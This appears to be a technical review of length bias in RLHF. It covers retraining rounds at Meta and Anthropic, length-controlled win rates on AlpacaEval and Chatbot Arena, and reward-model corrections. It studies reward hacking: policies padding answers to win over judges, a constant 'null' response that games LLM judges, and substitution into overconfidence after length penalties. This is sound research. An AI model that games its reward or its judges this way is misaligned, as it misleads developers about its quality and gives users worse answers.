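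In the length model, this resembles a penalty measured from the previous policy, even though the weights were reset to their starting values. Developers who say they restart every round may therefore still carry length over through their training examples.

Meta later changed the procedure because some abilities had deteriorated. For instance, the third version was worse than earlier versions at composing rhyming lines. Meta added the best answers from all previous versions to the fine-tuning data, which would also have slowed the growth in length if the earlier answers were shorter. After the fourth version, it also added a PPO stage. We cannot separate these effects using the published batch averages, because Meta did not report which version supplied which responses.

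### Pairs that are harder to tell apart

Meta's raters also recorded how much better the preferred answer was. Over successive batches, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Meta attributes this to improvements in its models, since it is harder to choose between two good answers.

Later batches contained more near-ties, which matters because reward models seem to rely on length most when comparisons offer little else to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the raters on 80.7 per cent of its own test pairs when one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7 per cent when the difference was negligible, so the later batches had more of the pairs it could learn least from. If raters favour the longer answer in near-ties, these batches could have strengthened the reward for length, but if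 they choose at random, the extra pairs would mostly have added noise. We can't tell from the ratings alone which happened.

Meta's developers reduced the influence of near-ties by adding a margin to the reward model's loss, so that a clear preference had to produce a larger difference in scores than a slight one. The batches also grew quickly, which limited the influence of the oldest labels. The first five batches contained less than 10 per cent of all comparisons and the last four contained 55 per cent, so Meta's own labels mainly concerned responses of about 250 tokens. In this respect, the length model's example with equal numbers of old and new labels is too pessimistic for Llama 2, although Meta also trained its reward models on older public datasets.

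To check for overoptimisation, Meta compared its reward model with a more general one trained on a range of public preference datasets. It observed no divergence between the two, and suggested that repeated updates might be helping to prevent it. This is encouraging, but it is a weak test for padding, because two reward models that favour length could both give a padded answer a high score. The public datasets Meta lists include WebGPT and answers from Stack Exchange, where the preferred answer also tends to be longer.

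### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Anthropic's 2022 assistant is a cleaner case, because its developers trained a new policy in every round instead of continuing with the old one. But they limited each response to 128 tokens during training. The average response in Anthropic's public helpfulness data was already 88 tokens, by Meta's count, so there was little room for growth. Weekly retraining could therefore have strengthened the preference for length without making the answers much longer.

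Comparisons became harder to judge at Anthropic, as they did at Meta. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with crowdworkers on 74 per cent of test pairs from the original model, 70 per cent of pairs of answers selected by an early reward model, and 67 per cent of pairs from the weekly policies. The researchers interpreted the decline as a sign that good answers are harder to tell apart. This difficulty is one step in a mechanism that could increase the reward for length, but neither company's record shows the next step, in which the reward model relies more on length as a result.

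Apparent overoptimisation also persisted through the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers' comparisons of successive snapshots showed that the final policy improved, but by less than the reward model's scores predicted. The predictions were based on single responses at the end of existing conversations, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models. When the researchers recalculated the predictions on the crowdworkers' own conversations, a significant part of the gap disappeared. The rest may reflect exploitable errors in the reward model, but no evidence links it to length.

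Anthropic's researchers were concerned that optimisation would make the policy's answers too uniform. To give raters more varied answers, they collected labels on several snapshots at once, from different stages of training and different rounds. This could affect how the reward model treated padding. If the answers included both concise and wordy ones, the labels could show whether the extra words were worth having. If the later snapshots were both wordier and better, however, the reward model could learn to associate length with quality. The pool of crowdworkers also changed during the project, and the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, so a change in preferences between rounds would have been difficult to interpret.

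### How strong the case for accumulation is

Retraining reward models on new labels reduces overoptimisation in simulation. Repeated seeds and a direct measure of gold reward support this finding. It is evidence against the simplest account of accumulation, in which every reward model is as easy to exploit as the last. However, the finding covers only errors that the gold model can expose, so it provides little evidence about the raters' own preference for length.

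Simulations also provide good evidence that damage can carry over when each round continues from the previous policy. Of all the experiments, this comes closest to demonstrating accumulation. The damage was a loss of overall quality in a 410-million-parameter model trained with almost no KL penalty, and the response lengths are unknown.

Longer responses in Meta's later batches are well documented, but their cause is unclear. The growth is equally consistent with padding that built up from version to version and with harder prompts and a different mix of tasks, and both explanations could have contributed. The slower growth in the last four batches does not settle the cause, since a weakening preference for length can produce the same pattern whether or not growth eventually stops.

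The measurements that would settle whether length exploitation accumulates across rounds of retraining appear to be unpublished. One is the average response length of each round's policy on a fixed set of prompts, which would remove the effect of changing requests. Another is the raters' own preference for length in each round. A company with labels like Meta's could partly answer the question without collecting new data, by calculating for each batch how often the longer answer won in comparisons on similar prompts. A rising share would suggest that later reward models were learning a stronger preference for length from the labels, while a falling share would suggest that raters had begun to resist it. Accumulation is a plausible hypothesis with several possible mechanisms, but no published experiment has tested it directly.

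## Comparing models with length held constant

Developers usually judge a new policy by comparing its answers with those of an earlier version or a standard model. If the judges prefer long answers, a policy that has only learned to pad will win more of these comparisons, and the developer will mistake the padding for progress. The bias is easy to miss because the raters or the reward model used in training often share it. Singhal and colleagues trained a policy with a reward based only on length, and it beat the SFT model about as often as policies trained on learned rewards did. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate which model would win if both wrote answers of the same length.

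### The 2020 adjustment

Stiennon and colleagues faced this problem because their policies wrote longer summaries than people did. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choices from the identities of the two policies and the logarithm of the ratio of their summaries' lengths. To estimate how one policy would do against another at equal length, they set the logarithm to zero.

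Adjusting for length lowered raters' preference for the policies over human-written summaries by about five percentage points. Raters would still have preferred the largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65 per cent of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between the policies and the supervised model. The task probably limited the effect of length, since a summary of a Reddit post leaves much less room for padding than an answer to an open question.

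Controlling for length can also favour the trained policy. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes a test on news articles of a policy trained with human feedback only on Reddit posts. The policy wrote short summaries, and with length controlled, raters scored the 6.7-billion-parameter version's summaries higher than the human-written ones.

A year later, OpenAI changed the raters' instructions instead. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters imagined that each summary had a budget equal to its own length, and chose the one that used its budget better. They were therefore meant to expect more from a 200-token summary than from a 100-token one. Length had an insignificant effect on their judgements, so the researchers saw no need for a statistical correction. The researchers also capped the summaries at between 128 and 384 tokens, depending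 on how much of the book a summary covered, so the instruction may not fully explain the result.

### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers use a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, its judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The original designers did not correct for length because human judges in their data had shown similar biases. Once the benchmark had a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could gain far more from those biases than they probably would have with human judges.

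Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ_x )

Here θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of this difference over all instructions, and φ is the weight of length in the verdict. γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects the model's chances. The function tanh is almost a straight line near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, so an extra 50 tokens matters much more when the answers are similar in length than when one is already far longer.

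Dubois and colleagues calculate the length-controlled win rate in three steps. They first estimate γ_x for every instruction using all the models on the leaderboard. They then estimate θ, φ and ψ for each model separately, so that adding a model does not change published scores. Finally, they remove the length term, which is the same as setting Δ to zero, and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

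An invented policy has θ = −0.4, φ = 1.0, s = 200 tokens and ψ = 0.3. It answers two instructions, one with γ_x = 1 and one with γ_x = −1, and each answer is 200 tokens longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the sum for the first instruction is −0.4 + 0.76 + 0.3 = 0.66, which gives the policy a 66 per cent chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.1 and the chance is 48 per cent. The table shows both instructions for this policy and for an earlier version that has the same coefficients but writes only 50 tokens more than the baseline.

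| Policy | First instruction | Second instruction | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 50 tokens longer than baseline | 54% | 39% | 46% | 40% |
| Later, 200 tokens longer than baseline | 66% | 52% | 59% | 40% |

The uncorrected win rate rises by 13 points, enough to move the policy ahead of the baseline. The length-corrected win rate doesn't change, because the later version of the policy differs from the earlier one only in length.

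### What the correction changes

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked several models either to be as concise as possible while giving all necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible. A score that measures the model should not depend much on these instructions. The table gives win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Standard | Standard, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
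|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction reduced a range of 41 points to about 10. For Mixtral, it removed nearly all of the variation. The other three models still gained 6 to 12 points by going from concise to detailed answers, which is close to their range before correction. Dubois and colleagues found that the spread relative to the size of the scores fell from about 25 to 10 per cent. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, because a concise answer can leave out something useful.

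Correcting for length changed the leaderboard considerably. In March 2024, an open model called Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, with a second model choosing the best of 16 sampled answers, had a win rate of 34.9 per cent before the correction, compared with 15.8 per cent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Snorkel's answers averaged 2,616 characters and GPT-4's averaged 1,140. After the correction, their win rates were almost equal, at 30.0 and 30.2 per cent. Snorkel's model and two other open models trained on preferences each fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias. However, ordinary training against a reward model that favours length would also have produced long answers, even if developers had not targeted the benchmark.

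Agreement with Chatbot Arena also improved. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical rankings. With so few models, the increase could be partly luck, and Dubois and colleagues' test gave a p-value of 0.07. Chatbot Arena is also an odd standard for a length correction, because its voters prefer longer answers too. The improvement makes sense if GPT-4 Turbo's preference for length was stronger than the voters', but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to length.

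### Style control on human votes

LMSYS added a similar correction, called style control, to Chatbot Arena's rankings in August 2024. It uses a regression to estimate each model's strength with length and formatting held constant. AlpacaEval's regression has a separate length effect for each model, while style control estimates one shared effect from all the votes, which is more stable but assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

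The table shows some of the changes in rank.

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Many models had nearly the same score, and several shared sixth place, so a small correction could move a model many places. Even so, the pattern fits a complaint LMSYS had heard from users, who wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and the Claude models so low. On a subset of harder prompts, correcting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus from fourteenth to seventh.

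Length had a much larger coefficient than formatting, but correcting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only two places, while correcting for formatting alone moved it eight. The effects of length and formatting are hard to separate because longer answers usually contain more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which suggests that the higher figure partly included the effect of length.

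Other rankings based on human votes also correct for length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Loading time matters because users may vote against a model because its answer was slow, and longer answers generally take longer to arrive.

### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

A dispute in April 2025 shows how much a model's ranking can depend on style, even after a correction for it. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version available for download.

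LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. On 8 April it wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It also changed its policies and promised to test the released version. A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was a "chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena" (quoted in AI News). LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised models, and Meta had labelled this one as experimental (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

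*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the experimental Llama 4 model's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Style control lowered the model from second place to fifth. By 12 April, the released version ranked 32nd.

The experimental version fell only to fifth under style control, still well above the other version, so the correction did not remove everything that separated the two. Ranks exaggerate the difference, since many models had similar scores, but the gap remains large. It could exist partly because Meta made the experimental version better at conversation and partly because the correction left out some features of style.

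Some evidence supports the latter. Arena's *Sentiment Control* added the number of emojis and the tone of the answer to the regression, using another language model to classify the tone. The experimental Maverick dropped in this ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more neutral, rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64 per cent of comparisons. Arena cautions that cheerful answers may also be better, and a correction based on votes alone cannot separate the effect of tone from that of quality.

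The episode is better evidence about evaluation than about repeated training. Meta's announcement describes alternating reinforcement learning with filtering prompts by difficulty, but it doesn't mention retraining a reward model on new human labels. It also doesn't explain how the experimental version differed, so the long answers may have come from one round of training, several rounds or a deliberate instruction.

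### When length carries the quality

Correcting for length assumes that the extra words did not make the answer better. If a model writes more on the questions it answers best, its longer answers will win for their content, but the regression will attribute those wins to length and the correction will remove credit for real quality. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

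Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) developed this objection in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, arguing that judges do not reward length on its own. They split the quality of an answer into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, the amount of information it contains. When GPT-4 repeated an answer three times, the text became longer but contained no new information, and the judge preferred the original.

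Hu and colleagues' alternative to the regression is AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that changes the baseline instead of the score. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each instruction, the shortest up to 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length range. This requires no assumption about how length affects the judge, but they acknowledge that a reference written to a word limit may be worse than one written freely.

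They also asked 25 people who worked with language models to compare GPT-4's answers under three prompts with both the standard baseline and the length-matched references. The "enhanced" prompt asked for detail, relevance and logic. All figures are percentage win rates.

| GPT-4 prompt | People, standard baseline | Length-controlled win rate | People, length-matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
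| Detailed | 61.6 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

The length-controlled win rate in the second column estimates the win rate at equal lengths, while the people in the first column compared answers of very different lengths, so the two should differ if length affects people's choices. Hu and colleagues compare these columns and conclude that the length-controlled win rate is badly misaligned with human judgement, since it is 24 points too high for concise answers and 17 too low for enhanced ones. The last column is a fairer comparison, and against it the errors shrink to about 6 points for concise answers, 2 for detailed and 10 for enhanced.

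The criticism is stronger for other models. Concise answers from Llama 3 70B had a length-controlled win rate of 25.7 per cent, but people preferred them to the length-matched references only 7.2 per cent of the time. For Qwen1.5 72B the figures were 31.0 and 8.6 per cent. Imperfect matching may account for some of this difference. The references in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 40-word answer would still be compared with a reference more than three times as long. Even so, the regression seems to score very short answers too highly.

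The length correction may be too harsh on very long answers. When Hu and colleagues used AlpacaEval to score five sets of GPT-4 reference answers, the uncorrected win rate rose from 21 per cent for the shortest set to 71 per cent for the set averaging 708 words. Over the same range, the corrected rate varied much less, from 44 to 54 per cent. The longest set averaged 913 words, compared with 364 for the baseline answers, and its win rate was 67 per cent uncorrected and 36 per cent corrected. Answers stretched to 900 words may well be worse, but the uncorrected rate fell by just four points, so most of the 18-point drop in the corrected rate probably comes from the correction.

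The correction is still useful despite these results, because developers need different measurements for different questions about length. A developer deciding which model users would choose needs the uncorrected human preference. If people like the longer answers because they contain more, the result should count that preference. Finding out whether a policy improved in ways other than writing more requires a comparison at equal length. A length-controlled win rate estimates the result of that comparison, and its errors are largest when the two models' answers differ greatly in length.

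### Winning without a good answer

Correcting for length can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues tested one by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Almost all the short answers lost, and the few full-length ones won. A simple regression attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do well if all its answers were full-length, so the correction raised its win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 per cent.

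To limit this, the method penalises large values of φ, so that the regression attributes wins and losses to the model's strength first and to length second. The penalty cut the cheating score to 12.2 per cent and hardly affected the scores of ordinary models. A rival method, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer with the win rate where it is shorter, was much easier to cheat. Truncation raised the score under that method by about 41 points.

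A more drastic attack gives the same irrelevant response to every instruction. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that such a "null model" achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 per cent on AlpacaEval. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, two other benchmarks that use language models as judges. Correcting for length could not prevent this, because the response manipulated the judge in ways other than length.

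The researchers built that response on purpose, and it would not fool anyone who read it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same trick. But the attack shows that a high length-controlled win rate does not prove that answers are good, particularly if developers train against the judge or use its scores to choose between policies.

Even without an attack, the correction leaves the judge's other preferences in place. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared language-model judges' preferences with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation. Reading a sample of the winning answers is therefore a sensible check on any automatic win rate and takes little effort.

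### Corrected scores over several rounds

Developers would need to compare each training round's policy with the same baseline on the same prompts, and report its average response length and its uncorrected and corrected win rates. If length and the uncorrected rate rise while the corrected rate stays flat, as in the invented example, later rounds have probably added little that the judge values except length. A rise in both rates would suggest that something else improved too. If the uncorrected rate holds steady while the corrected rate falls, longer answers may be hiding a decline.

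The studies of repeated training that report length-corrected scores differ on whether those scores keep rising as answers lengthen. These studies used scoring models to provide the training signal, so they do not show how the corrected scores would change over rounds of new human labels.

Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the open model Tülu 2 before and after one stage of preference training with DPO. Answers grew from roughly 190 words to 275. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points for the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. The gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against length-matched references.

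By that count, between 68 and 84 per cent of the gain remained. However, all the models started from a higher win rate against the matched references, and a rise from 6 to 9 per cent is a smaller improvement than one from 3 to 6. On the log-odds scale that the regressions use, only between a half and two thirds of the gain remained. By both calculations, DPO did more than make responses longer, but an uncorrected win rate overstated the improvement.

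The AlpacaEval correction may become less reliable in later rounds. Its regression estimates each model's length effect from instructions on which the model's answer was longer or shorter than usual, relative to the baseline. If a late-round policy adds about 200 tokens to every answer, this relative length varies little across instructions. The regression then cannot separate better answers from constant padding, and the penalty on the length coefficient φ makes it attribute the gain to the model's quality. A flat corrected win rate would still be informative, but a rising one could reflect padding that the correction missed.

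One solution is to fit a single length effect across the policies from all rounds, as LMSYS does for the models in its ranking. The early policies would supply the shorter answers that the late ones lack. Another is to ask every policy for both brief and detailed answers, so that each policy's answers vary in length. In either case, the evaluators should use the same judge throughout, because a new judge with a different preference for length could change the scores even if the policies had not improved.

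With human labels, the length coefficient may be more useful than the corrected win rate. Developers already know which policies wrote the answers in each pair, how long the answers were and which one the rater preferred. They could fit the regression of Stiennon and colleagues to each round's labels separately and see whether the length coefficient rises or falls. This would be better than counting how often the longer answer won, because newer policies may be both better and wordier, and the regression accounts for which policy wrote each answer. Longer answers from the same policy may still contain more information, so the coefficient would not isolate raters' preference for padding.

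## Taking length out of the reward, and what is exploited instead

Developers who find that raters' labels favour length in every round can change the reward model so that it stops rewarding length before they optimise the policy again. The simplest way is to balance the data by length, but on WebGPT this left a reward model barely better than guessing. Later methods keep the data and try to separate length from quality, which usually shortens the policy's answers. Whether the answers also improve depends on what else the reward model scores highly, because training will still push the policy towards it.

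### Separate scores for length and quality

In 2024, Chen, Zhu and colleagues proposed ODIN, a reward model with two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the length output to correlate with response length as strongly as possible and the quality output not to correlate with it at all, while the two together learn to predict the raters' choices. The developers then discard the length output and optimise the policy against the quality output.

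*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared ODIN with an ordinary reward model on WebGPT, using the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model. ODIN weakened the correlation between length and score but also lowered accuracy. The policy trained with ODIN averaged 206 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for the ordinary policy and 198 for the SFT model. Its answers were no better overall than the ordinary policy's, winning 28 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and losing 31 per cent.

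### A correction that depends on the question

ODIN discards every preference for length, including justified ones. Bu and colleagues argue instead that the right length depends on the question. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy probably wants a sentence. Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), therefore keeps the length output and adds a third output that sets its weight:

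r(x, y) = q(x, y) + w(x) · l(x, y)

Here q is the quality score, l is the length score, and w is a weight that the reward model calculates from the prompt alone. The policy can gain a lot by writing more on prompts where w is large, but little where w is close to zero.

The table shows the results on WebGPT. The last column gives the share of comparisons each policy won and lost against the ordinary policy, and the rest were ties.

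| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where raters chose the longer answer | Errors where raters chose the shorter answer | Policy's answer length (tokens) | Won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

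ALBM's policy gave shorter answers than the ordinary policy and still beat it, so a judge's preference for length cannot explain the win. But the paper does not give the number of comparisons, so the nine-point margin could be partly luck.

There is less evidence that the method works by adapting to the question. Bu and colleagues call a pair "length-sensitive" if the longer answer was preferred and "length-neutral" if the shorter one was, so the same question can appear in both groups. ALBM made fewer errors than ODIN in the first group and more in the second, as would any reward model that kept a mild preference for length on every question.

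A more direct test used answers from four Reddit communities, including ones for baking and legal advice. The researchers lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much this changed the reward model's accuracy. ALBM depended on length more in the communities where people's ratings followed length more closely, while ODIN generally depended on it little. This supports the idea of adapting to the question, but four communities is a small sample.

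Bu and colleagues also tried two other datasets and two other base models. ALBM was more accurate in all four tests than ODIN and balancing, which remove length uniformly, so the objection to uniform removal has good support. But the ordinary reward model was more accurate than ALBM in three of the tests, by up to 1.7 points, so it is less clear that an adaptive correction makes a reward model more accurate.

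### Pairs that differ in only one respect

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, changed the training data instead. Ordinary pairs can't show whether an answer won because it was long or because it contained more, since the two usually go together. They therefore made counterfactual pairs, which vary the length or the content of the same answer.

They took 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites kept the meaning but added or removed filler and repetition. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by leaving out details. This produced about 945,000 new pairs.

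A reference reward model then ranked each original pair, first as written and then with the rewrites that changed only length. The researchers counted a pair as biased if the ranking reversed for more than half of these rewrites, and 47 per cent of pairs met this test. Suppose the reference model ranked a long answer A above a short answer B, but ranked B higher once A was cut to B's length. The researchers then trained the new reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content.

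The researchers trained two policies with PPO, one against the original reward model and one against the corrected model, and compared both with Llama 2 7B Chat. The correction raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent and reduced average answer length by 45 per cent. Length-controlled win rates seem to score very short answers too highly, but the win rate without length control also rose, from 28.5 to 32.6 per cent.

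The corrected reward model was surprisingly poor. On RewardBench it chose the better answer 50.6 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had preferred a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25 to 49 per cent. It had stopped favouring long answers, but there is little sign that it had become good at recognising better ones.

It is unclear why such a weak reward model produced a much better policy. The SFT model's answers were already as long as the original PPO policy's, so cutting rambling text may have helped. But short answers alone were evidently not enough, because Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with their own version of ODIN, and it won only 11 per cent of uncorrected comparisons even though its answers were about as long as the new policy's.

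The labels are another weak point because they come from the reference reward model, not from people. If that model scored a shortened answer incorrectly, the next reward model would learn the error from the new pair.

### Why a test on fixed answers passes

Researchers often support a length correction by showing that scores no longer correlate with length on a fixed set of answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that this evidence is much weaker than it looks, and uses a simple correction to explain why.

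Suppose that developers measure several features of each answer in the set, such as its length and how confident it sounds, and fit a linear regression that predicts the reward model's scores from them. Let g be the coefficient for length, which is how much the score rises per token when the other features stay the same. The correction, called a projection, subtracts the length term:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · len(y)

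If the estimated length coefficient, g, is 0.01, the correction takes one point from a 100-token answer and three from a 300-token answer. When the developers fit the same regression to the corrected scores, the length coefficient is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 and the other coefficients stay the same. This happens whatever the reward model has learned and whether or not the long answers deserved their scores. The corrected scores will therefore always pass this test for length if it uses the same answers that were used to estimate g.

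The policy generates its own answers rather than choosing from that set, and training makes those with high corrected scores more probable. These answers can differ greatly from the test answers in length and other features. For example, if scores level off as answers get longer, as Zhao and colleagues found, a correction estimated from short answers will penalise long ones too heavily.

The projection can also change how strongly the KL penalty restrains the policy. If a correction halves all differences in score, the penalty becomes twice as large relative to the reward, so the policy will change less. Accuracy tests cannot detect this because the reward model still ranks every pair in the same order.

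*Reward Bias Substitution* shows the problem with a correction from Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, but a policy learns which answers to the same prompt score higher. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now gave shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five gave longer answers higher scores.

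The researchers then used corrected reward models to select the best of several answers to each prompt. The length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. In every case, the correction had looked successful in the pooled test.

### What can happen to the policy

A correction for length can change other features because they tend to occur together. Shapira and colleagues' rule for weak optimisation, which also holds exactly in the paper's simplest mathematical example, gives the size of the effect. Subtracting the length term changes the average of another feature by about

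−g · cov(length, feature) / β

where cov is the covariance among the starting model's answers and β is the KL coefficient. If the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, length and expressed confidence have a negative covariance. Taking away the reward for length then makes the policy sound more confident, even if the reward for confidence has not changed.

The paper sorts the possible outcomes by whether true quality rises and whether the policy shifts towards or away from another feature irrelevant to quality. The table below illustrates these outcomes with invented numbers. Length, confidence and accuracy are in standard deviations, accuracy stands for true quality, and g and β are both 0.5. Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row.

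| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Success |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Neutral substitution |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

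The reward model and the correction are the same throughout, and only the starting model differs. Measured on a separate, fixed set of answers, the length coefficient would fall from 0.5 to 0 in every case.

The paper proves a more general version of this. It constructs four starting models for which success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection all give the same results on a fixed set of answers, so no score calculated from that set can distinguish these outcomes, even if it uses the true quality of every answer. The proof shows that such tests can mislead, but not how often. They are still of some use in practice. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues that the paper cites, the accuracy of ten reward models on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well PPO worked.

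A second proof shows that measuring the answers of the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This is less surprising, because the outcomes are defined using those same measurements.

The last row, where the policy gives equally accurate answers in fewer words, counts as "no effect" because the paper assumes that length itself does not affect true quality. Under that assumption, removing pure padding does not count as an improvement, though many users would call it a success. Applying these categories to verbosity therefore requires a measure of quality that takes the reader's time into account.

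### Shorter answers and overconfidence

To test for substitution during training, the researchers optimised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that stayed fixed throughout. They subtracted a length penalty from its scores:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · len(y) / 100

The researchers set the length penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting. Each run lasted 600 steps on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a limit of 256 tokens per answer. The penalty has the same form as the projection, but the researchers chose its size instead of estimating it from the reward model's scores. At the highest setting, 25 extra tokens lower the reward by two points, which is a severe penalty on the Bradley–Terry scale.

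They then tested general knowledge with MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions, and TriviaQA, which requires answers in the model's own words. The policies also had to give the probability that each TriviaQA answer was correct. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so lower is better. The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
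|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 (0.23–0.28) | 0.30 (0.26–0.34) | 0.41 (0.32–0.50) |

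With the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, but the policies made more mistakes on TriviaQA and were more confident in their answers. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, as the chance that a correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. MMLU accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the penalty worked.

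Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the harm, but weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, that the policy makes up for lost reward by sounding confident.

Average confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the drop in accuracy accounts for about four fifths of the growth in the gap between them. The paper notes that reward models often score confident answers highly, but it does not measure whether this one did. Pressure to be brief might have damaged the policy's answers directly. Training some policies on the length penalty without the reward model would help separate these explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, exploiting other sources of reward could not be the main cause.

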